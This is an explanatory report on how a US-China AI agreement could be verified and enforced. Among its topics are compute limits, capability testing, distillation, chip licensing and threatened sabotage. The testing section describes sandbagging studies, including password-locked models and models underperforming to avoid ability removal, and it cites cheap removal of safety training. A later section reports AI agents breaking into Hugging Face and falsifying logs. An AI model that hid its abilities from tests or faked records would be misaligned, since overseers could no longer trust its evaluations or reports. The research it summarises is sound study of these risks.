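If an agreement limits training compute, it doesn't have to define dangerous software, because inspectors can count the operations used in training instead. But the count is useful only as a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and it becomes less accurate every year as algorithms improve.

Suppose two blocs ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and research halves the compute needed for a given ability every year. After one year, a legal run can produce a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement began. After three years, it can produce one that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶, eight times the limit, without any violation for inspectors to find.

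The real rate may be faster. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how each rate would affect the limit over three years. The last column uses the same assumptions about chips as the previous section.

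| Compute needed halves every | Original compute that a legal run matches after three years | Limit that would keep abilities constant | H100s for a 90-day run at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 12 months | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 8 months | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |
| 5 months | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.8 × 10²³ | 220 |

The blocs could lower the limit each year to keep up, but then they would have to find smaller and smaller sites. After three years at any of these rates, a forbidden run would take fewer than 6,000 H100s, few enough that satellites could miss them.

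These figures are uncertain. The estimate covers only the period up to 2023, and it measures how well models predict text on standard tests, not whether they can do anything dangerous. A fixed limit would still slow the agreement's members down, because without it they could use bigger training runs as well as better algorithms.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed techniques such as giving a model access to tools, writing better instructions for it, or having it produce many answers and picking the best. Most improved scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

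If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year for three years, and a further fivefold gain came on top, a model trained within the limit could match one trained with 40 times the limit. This is a rough estimate because the gains vary by task. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, so the models do better on hard problems when users devote more compute to each answer.

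A treaty could also limit inference, but inspectors would then have to know about every running copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center, and monitoring that data center closely. This might work for a model whose developer wants to keep it secret, but not for one that anyone can download.

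### Testing the model itself

Negotiators could instead limit what models can do, for example by banning any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Inspectors would need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. They could compute a fingerprint of the tested weights, like the commitments described in the previous section, and require secure chips to report the fingerprint of the weights running on them. If the fingerprints match, the weights are identical.

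However, models with identical weights can behave differently, because a developer can change a model's standing instructions or give it new tools without changing the weights. The fingerprint would have to cover those too. Any further training changes the weights, so each update would need a new test. A company could also run a second, undeclared model, which inspectors could discover only by accounting for the company's chips.

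The tests have to be secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. Both sides could inspect the testing equipment, for instance in the neutral data center mentioned earlier, while only the tester knew the questions. But a government whose model fails a rival's secret test can't judge whether the test was fair. Good questions about making weapons also reveal what the tester knows about making them.

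Even a fair test can miss rare failures. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a random sample, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that it complies with fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. If users sent a million of them, it could still comply with up to 1,000. The estimate also may not hold for people trying to misuse the model, because they don't choose their requests at random.

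A harder problem is that a model may perform below its ability in a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently when tested. The company admitted in 2015 that their software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The cheating came to light after researchers measured exhaust on the road.

AI developers could make a model hide its abilities during tests. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues got leading models to score badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that a little extra training on a few good examples often brought hidden abilities back.

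Inspectors would need permission to train the model as well as question it. Training requires much more access, and it works best when inspectors already have good examples of the ability they are looking for.

A model might also underperform on tests without its developer's involvement. In 2024 the research group Apollo Research gave models arithmetic problems along with documents saying that developers would remove that ability from models that scored well. Some models then gave more wrong answers. The experiment was artificial, but it suggests that a government could submit a model in good faith and still get a misleading result.

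A high score on a test proves more than a low one. A model that explains how to make a virus clearly has that ability, but one that fails to explain it may lack the ability or be hiding it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of testing is so new that many properties may remain impossible to test even if the security problems are solved.

### Published and copied models

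Some developers publish their models' weights. This can be detected without inspectors, but no penalty can undo it, and people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 undoing the safety training of one of Meta's published models, as they report in *BadLlama*. A ban on publishing would have to deter even the first breach, because one breach may be enough to cause the harm.

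Export controls do little here because the American rules exempt published software. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

Both governments also have reasons to encourage publication. Chinese companies are trying to get their cheap open models adopted worldwide, and some American companies already use them, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States needed more open models of its own to counter China.

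Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, a customer can send the model a great many questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The new model can gain much of the original's ability with far less compute. Distillation is therefore another way around a compute threshold, because the smaller training run can be legal.

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, so many could have looked like ordinary customers. The US government has since accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American models' abilities. According to the Associated Press, China replied that the United States wanted a monopoly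 on the AI industry.

An international body would struggle to settle this dispute. The main evidence is in the American companies' records, which contain customers' private messages. The new model's answers prove little by themselves, since the internet is full of text written by AI and a developer may train on it without meaning to copy anyone. The accused are companies, so proof of copying would not by itself implicate the Chinese government.

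It is also unclear what rule the copying would break. Anthropic's terms of service forbid it, but they bind customers, not governments. The 2015 pledge covers the hacking of trade secrets, and it is doubtful that questioning a model through a fraudulent account would count. The two governments would have to agree on a new rule and on how much copying from a rival's model is too much.

### Can anyone check research?

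Since better algorithms weaken compute limits, an agreement might also try to limit research on them. Such a limit would be hard to verify, because a few people can develop an idea on ordinary computers and test it on a small number of chips. In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued against relying on any Chinese promise about AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His claim about verification is close to the truth for research, but too sweeping for large data centers, as the previous section showed.

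Developing an algorithm leaves less physical evidence than nuclear research, which needs special materials. Even in nuclear research, inspectors have missed small experiments. In 2000, South Korean scientists secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers. The IAEA learned of it four years later, when South Korea reported it after accepting the Additional Protocol.

A drop in published papers can be a sign of hidden research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. But leading AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so a lack of papers is now only weak evidence of a hidden project.

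*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews with researchers as likely to be effective. The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 18 percent with 100 people and 86 percent with 1,000.

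| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it within a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 300 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

With 300 people, the chance of a leak is just below the 47 percent found earlier to be needed to deter a cheat who expects a lasting lead. Ten people would almost certainly keep the secret for a year. Whistleblowers are therefore a better check on big engineering projects than on research into new algorithms.

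Interviews can also mislead, because frightened people behave much the same whether or not they have something to hide. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most of the scientists that UN inspectors wanted to interview in private insisted on having an official or a tape recorder present. This looked like concealment, but the weapons programs no longer existed.

AI is also doing more of the research, which leaves fewer people to interview. The same 2024 paper suggests designing AI systems to refuse work that would break an international agreement. According to the paper, this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of development, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that has a model's weights could train the refusal out of it, as the BadLlama team did with Meta's safeguards, so built-in refusals would mainly restrain people who use a model that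 someone else controls.

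## How would an AI agreement between rival blocs be enforced?

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI in a way either side could check. In 2026 they agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and, according to one American official, to keep people in charge of military decisions. Researchers have designed stricter agreements with penalties, but no government has adopted one.

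### What the two governments have agreed so far

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Associated Press reported that little had come of it by mid-September. At their Washington summit later that month, the leaders scheduled the dialogue for November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). CBS News reported that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share technology while the country led by a year or more.

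The channel is meant for accidents that could look like attacks. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI. If such agents got into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could mistake the accident for sabotage.

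Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would handle communication for each government. Reporting may also be uneven, since most known incidents come from American companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

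The November understanding is even vaguer. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's account mentioned only keeping AI under human control, without specific limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump favored at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

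Without definitions, the understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI rules out very little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Even approving each strike may mean little, since an officer who approves 100 machine-selected targets an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions but is no easier to check.

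In early December, the US and Chinese militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026). Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Five designs

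The main proposals for enforcing a stricter agreement differ in who would detect violations, who would judge them, what the consequences would be, and what would stop a government from abusing its power to punish.

| Design | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | Penalty | What restrains the punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Auditors from an international body | The same body | Lost export markets | Published standards |
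| Chip supply | Inspectors at the buyer's data centers | Mostly the seller | No more chips | Lost sales and retaliation |
| A halt led by the US and China | Inspectors and both countries' spies | Both governments together, or each alone if they disagree | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | A dispute procedure and mutual vetoes |
| Limits built into chips | The chips, or separate inspectors | Whoever holds the keys | The chips stop | The need for several signatures |
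| Threatened sabotage | Each government's spies | Each government alone | Anything from cyberattacks to bombing | Fear of retaliation |

### Closing markets to uncertified countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organization that would audit countries rather than companies. It would certify countries whose governments enforced common standards on AI developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips.

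One model for enforcement is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Its members evaluate one another's laws and enforcement, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

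The United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force, so they can accept outside evaluation on some subjects. But the task force decides by consensus and has never listed either of them. An AI organization would have the same difficulty. If it withdrew China's certification, every other member would have to give up a large part of its trade, and many would presumably try to avoid doing so.

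Companies also use AI in so many products that customs officers could not easily tell which goods to stop. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar ban on goods made with CFCs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that certification aimed at civilian AI is not designed to stop a major government from evading it. Certification suits smaller countries better, since they need foreign markets more than those markets need them.

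### Trading chips for inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests a similar bargain for AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, and keep chips from countries that might undercut the rules.

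A seller could also offer this bargain to a rival, supplying chips in return for information about how the rival used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that American companies could sell more chips without giving up the security goals behind the export controls if inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips.

This penalty works slowly, and it limits the buyer's future growth more than it stops the breach, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s, imports 60,000 a year and makes the equivalent of 20,000 a year itself. If the seller cuts it off, after a year it will have 120,000 chips instead of 180,000. That is a third fewer, but at the speed assumed earlier, 120,000 chips can still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days.

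Countries may lift trade restrictions even if the target has not changed the behavior that prompted them, as happened in nuclear trade with India. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and supplier countries formed a group to tighten their rules. India kept its weapons program, and in 2008 the same group agreed to let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology again.

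The bargain also depends on the buyer wanting the chips. China's government has held back imports of chips that Washington had approved for sale, and China's own production is growing. China has good reason not to rely on a seller that can stop deliveries whenever it likes. It might trust the bargain more if the seller had to convince an independent panel before cutting it off, but the seller would then have less control than it has now.

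### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while allowing people to keep using existing systems. Its main limits are:

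- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments must ban research that would make general AI more capable or make violations harder to detect.

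These limits are strict enough that the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model like R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 and trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule on small groups of chips supports the limit on training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. After two years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 200 days, which is why they would ban research as well.

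Investigators had to prove a thief's purpose under the 2015 hacking pledge, which weakened it. The draft treaty also avoids this problem, by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues propose a technical body to run the system, overseen by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council would also approve challenge inspections, so either government could apparently block an inspection of itself. The proposal partly makes up for this by having each government separately verify the other's conduct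 with its own intelligence services.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt its project. The draft agreement includes a dispute procedure meant to prevent unnecessary action. Enforcement seems most workable against a third country, which would face the United States and China together. If either of those two founders broke the rules, the other would have to sanction or attack a nuclear power, probably without the council's approval.

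Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the treaty and that the United States would give up its lead in AI by joining. They think a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt with China but no other countries would last perhaps a couple of years. They therefore suggest starting with transparency measures and adding limits in stages.

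### Who holds the key to the chips?

Agreements could also limit AI through the chips it runs on. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a digital license to run at full speed. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one, signed with a secret key. The paper also describes chips that can exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group, which makes large training runs impractical but still lets owners run trained models for customers.

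Chips that need a license stop working unless someone acts to keep them running. Under the other designs, a punisher has to act after a breach, which is politically difficult. How licensing works in practice depends on who has to sign the licenses.

| Rule for renewing Bloc B's licenses | If Bloc A accuses B falsely | If B really cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Either bloc can refuse | B's chips stop | B's chips stop |
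| Both blocs have to refuse | B's chips keep running | B blocks the penalty |
| Two of three key holders decide, one of them neutral | The neutral holder decides | The neutral holder decides |

If any one government could trigger penalties, as in the Iran deal's snapback procedure, a mistaken or insincere government could set them off. If both blocs had to agree, an offender could veto its own punishment, as permanent members can in the Security Council. Giving a neutral party the power to enforce would work only if both blocs trusted it and neither could bribe, hack or threaten it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through chips, because a tool that can switch off a country's computers is dangerous in one government's hands.

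The length of the license also affects how long a cheat can keep using its chips after it is caught. With 30-day licenses, a cheat caught at a random moment would have 15 days left on average. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could finish the whole run on one full license. Licenses for a fixed number of operations would prevent this, but an owner that used up its operations early could lose its chips in the middle of legitimate work. The penalty would also fall on any hospitals or power companies that relied on those chips.

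Owners would also try to remove the limits. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, and by May 2022 programmers had found a way around the restriction. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install an update that added limits to existing chips, so inspectors would still have to know where the chips are.

China already suspects that American chips contain hidden controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switch. A chip with a declared kill switch would be hard to sell in China unless the Chinese government held one of the keys and Chinese chips had the same limits, with the United States holding a key to those.

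### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that rival blocs may not need a signed agreement. They argue that a government that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would disable the rival's project before it succeeded, and that expecting this deters both sides from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

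The threatened actions would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. They could escalate to attacks on power plants or cooling systems and finally to bombing data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. The threat involves no court, council or inspector and does not depend on allies. It also applies to countries that have not joined any agreement.

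Critics doubt that governments would see enough of each other's AI projects for the threat of sabotage to work. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) argues that governments have much less insight into these projects than into each other's missiles, and that there is no clear point at which an attack becomes justified. A satellite can show a large data center but not a better algorithm, which can bring a project much closer to success.

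Even a successful attack may only cause a delay. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. An AI developer that saves its unfinished model every ten minutes would lose at most ten minutes' work if a cyberattack stopped training. To do lasting damage, an attacker would have to corrupt the saved copies or destroy the chips.

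Destroying chips on a rival's territory is an act of war. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that threatening to do so could worsen a crisis between the United States and China. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centers, spread them out or put them underground, which would also make any later agreement harder to verify. The strikes on Iran also showed governments that opening a site to inspectors does not protect it from being bombed.

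Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked without precise red lines. Nuclear powers have left some of their threats vague. But they could see a missile launch, whereas a government could mistake a harmless AI project for a dangerous one and start a needless conflict by sabotaging it.

### What to do when the evidence is unclear

Under any of these designs, a government will usually have suspicions before it has proof, and a first alarm can be weak evidence. Suppose a country is running a forbidden project in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a check raises an alarm in 80 percent of the guilty cases and 10 percent of the innocent ones. That makes 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only 30 percent of alarms point to a real breach. If two more checks, equally accurate and independent of the first, also raise alarms, the chance of a real breach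 rises to about 96 percent.

| Checks that all raise an alarm | Chance of a real breach | Breaches still under suspicion, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40 |
| 2 | 77% | 32 |
| 3 | 96% | 26 |

A government that bombs a data center after the first alarm would be wrong seven times out of ten. Waiting for three alarms would make such mistakes rare, but the government would miss almost half of the breaches. Real checks are less independent than in this example, because an unusual but legal program might set off all of them.

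An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a way between acting too soon and waiting too long, in the form of responses that increase with suspicion:

- The inspecting side can ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those in past arms control treaties.
- It can investigate a particular site or group of employees more closely, for example by checking more of its chips and records. This is expensive for the side under inspection too, so it has a reason to keep its records in order.
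- Its checks can reveal more than usual. A check that normally answers only yes or no might release a few thousand characters, and in the end an inspector might read the code, at the price of exposing secrets.
- In extreme cases it can demand that some or all of the other side's AI data centers shut down while it investigates.
- It can impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

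Negotiators could write the agreement so that refusing to answer questions or admit inspectors is itself a violation. The other side would then not have to prove what the refusal was meant to hide.

A shutdown guarantees that no violation is happening at the declared sites, but it is expensive. If a company bought 100,000 H100s for $30,000 each and expected them to last four years, every idle day would waste about $2 million of hardware, not counting lost business. An honest country would accept shutdowns only if they were rare, and might want compensation when the suspicion proved false.

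Partial penalties can deter a country that commits many small violations, none of them provable. Suppose the full penalty is 20 points and a single alarm brings 30 percent of it, or 6 points. A country that gains 2 points a year by cheating and sets off an alarm in 80 percent of years would lose an average of 4.8 points a year in penalties. An innocent country that sets off an alarm one year in ten would lose an average of 0.6. The agreement is worth 2 points a year to each side in the payoff table at the start, so honest members would still want it, but false alarms would use up almost a third of the benefit.

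### Why some breaches are found too late

These steps take time, and a large data center may finish a training run quickly. The table assumes that a site with 100,000 H100s uses all its chips for one run at 40 percent of peak speed. Actual runs would be slower, especially short ones, because work does not divide perfectly among so many chips.

| Size of the run | Time to finish it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours |
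| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days |

With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors who check the records weekly would have about three weeks to question the owner and get a run stopped. A big site could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP overnight, so inspectors would have to be there permanently, or the chips would have to block the run.

Once a model is trained, its owner can copy it quickly. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. After that, shutting down or bombing the data center does not remove the model. Inspectors cannot confirm that the owner has deleted every copy, so other countries would have to rely on its promise, whereas a country that exceeds a limit on warheads can end the breach by cutting the excess.

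Discovering a violation late also weakens the penalty. If the offender gains a lasting lead from the model, it may be able to withstand sanctions that would have deterred it earlier, or to threaten the countries imposing them. The other side then has less reason to keep to the agreement, because its own restraint no longer protects it.

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI training before anyone produces a dangerous model. They argue that once such a model existed, an agreement would have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train one, which would require far more intrusive inspections. Because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, they set the limit low and accept that it will block many harmless runs.

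### Can a deal work without trust?

David Sacks objects that Washington can neither trust China nor verify its promises. He said China would "race ahead" if American developers paused, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also thinks fear of AI is turning into "a panic" and that companies can manage the risks themselves. In May 2026, however, he suggested that the two countries might agree on computer security standards, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

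Shlomit Wagman, who helped lead the Financial Action Task Force's work on risk, accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries do not trust each other, but argues that they could still make a workable agreement. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work must slow down or stop when they appear, instead of negotiating a general speed limit. The signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models that try to manipulate their own safety tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating only has to be likely enough to be discovered, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

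This is the condition from the repeated game, with q and the penalty replacing trust. It answers Sacks only if q can be high enough, and most of Wagman's warning signs are harder to check than the number of chips. Outsiders can estimate a data center's computing power, but they would rely mainly on the company to tell them how much research is being done by AI. A company close to a warning sign would have a strong incentive to delay reporting it.

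Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether the race to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race dangerous, because it could lead to war or a loss of control. If both governments understood this, they would face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Enforcement would then depend more on reassuring each side that the other is holding back than on punishing violations.

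Suppose that if one or both blocs race, there is a chance x of a disaster that costs each bloc 20 points. In the payoff table, if the other bloc complies, racing brings 5 − 20x points and complying brings 3, so complying is better when x exceeds 10 percent. If the other bloc races, the risk of disaster is the same whatever the first bloc does, and racing is better by 1 point. A bloc should therefore comply only if x exceeds 10 percent and it believes the other will comply with a probability of at least 1/(20x − 1).

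| Chance that racing ends in disaster (x) | Confidence needed that the other side complies |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | No amount is enough without a penalty |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% |

The scores are invented, but the pattern explains why people who agree about verification can disagree about enforcement. Someone who puts the danger at 25 percent will think an agreement needs only modest checks and hardly any penalties, while someone who puts it at 2 percent will see an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which only credible punishment can secure compliance. A trust dilemma also requires both governments to see the danger, and each to know that the other sees it. If Washington believes that Beijing thinks the risk is small, it will expect Beijing to race.

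### What Chinese officials and experts say

Chinese officials have expressed concern about the danger. In summer 2026 Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to AFP. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security warned that AI threatened the country's political security and infrastructure, and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He treated the danger as partly American, so his warning does not show that Beijing would restrain its own developers.

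Beijing also objects to the terms on which Americans propose restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for slower AI development worldwide but wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. The Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times compared the plan to a Cold War playbook. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies. The Associated Press reported all three reactions on 17 September.

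The demand that the United States go first is partly a bargaining position, but it also reflects a fair concern about enforcement. The American president has rejected slowing AI development, so China cannot easily tell whether Washington would stop an American company from breaking an agreement. A government that promised to prevent oversized training runs would need domestic rules strong enough to keep that promise.

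In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States works with Japan, Britain, Australia and others on AI supply chains. Neither group includes the other's leader, so neither is a natural place to judge a dispute between the two groups.

Some Chinese experts are more hopeful. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing that China and the United States should build up their dialogue on AI.

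Joint work by experts has gone further than the official talks. In November twelve experts from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the other side can check, and compare checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They want the two countries to develop verification methods that both can trust, and acknowledge that some existing methods are much less mature than others. Such research could begin before the two sides agree on any limit, though it doesn't bind either government.

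### Which facts divide them

Much of this dispute is about a few factual questions. Sacks and the verification researchers disagree about whether inspectors would catch a violator before it finished training a dangerous model. A joint trial at a working data center, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it, could narrow this disagreement. It would show less about hidden sites, and nothing about whether a government would be willing to respond to a violation.

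They also disagree about the danger. Sacks thinks companies can manage it, while Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a decades-long halt. In the calculation above, a deal that needs heavy penalties when x is below 10 percent needs fairly little assurance when x is 25 percent. No experiment can measure x directly, but serious accidents or better safety methods could shift both governments' estimates.

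The penalty needed to enforce an agreement also depends on how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts. If a rival can copy any advance within months, ordinary reciprocity might be enough, but a lasting lead would require a much heavier penalty. Trump puts the American lead at one to two years and wants to keep it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to keep competing.

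People disagree about whether either government would impose a penalty that also hurt itself. Wagman's plan depends on making cheating harmful to the cheater. In their dispute over chips and minerals, both governments have so far preferred to protect their trade. That may be sensible in a trade dispute, but it gives each side some reason to doubt that the other would accept serious harm to itself to punish a breach of an AI agreement.
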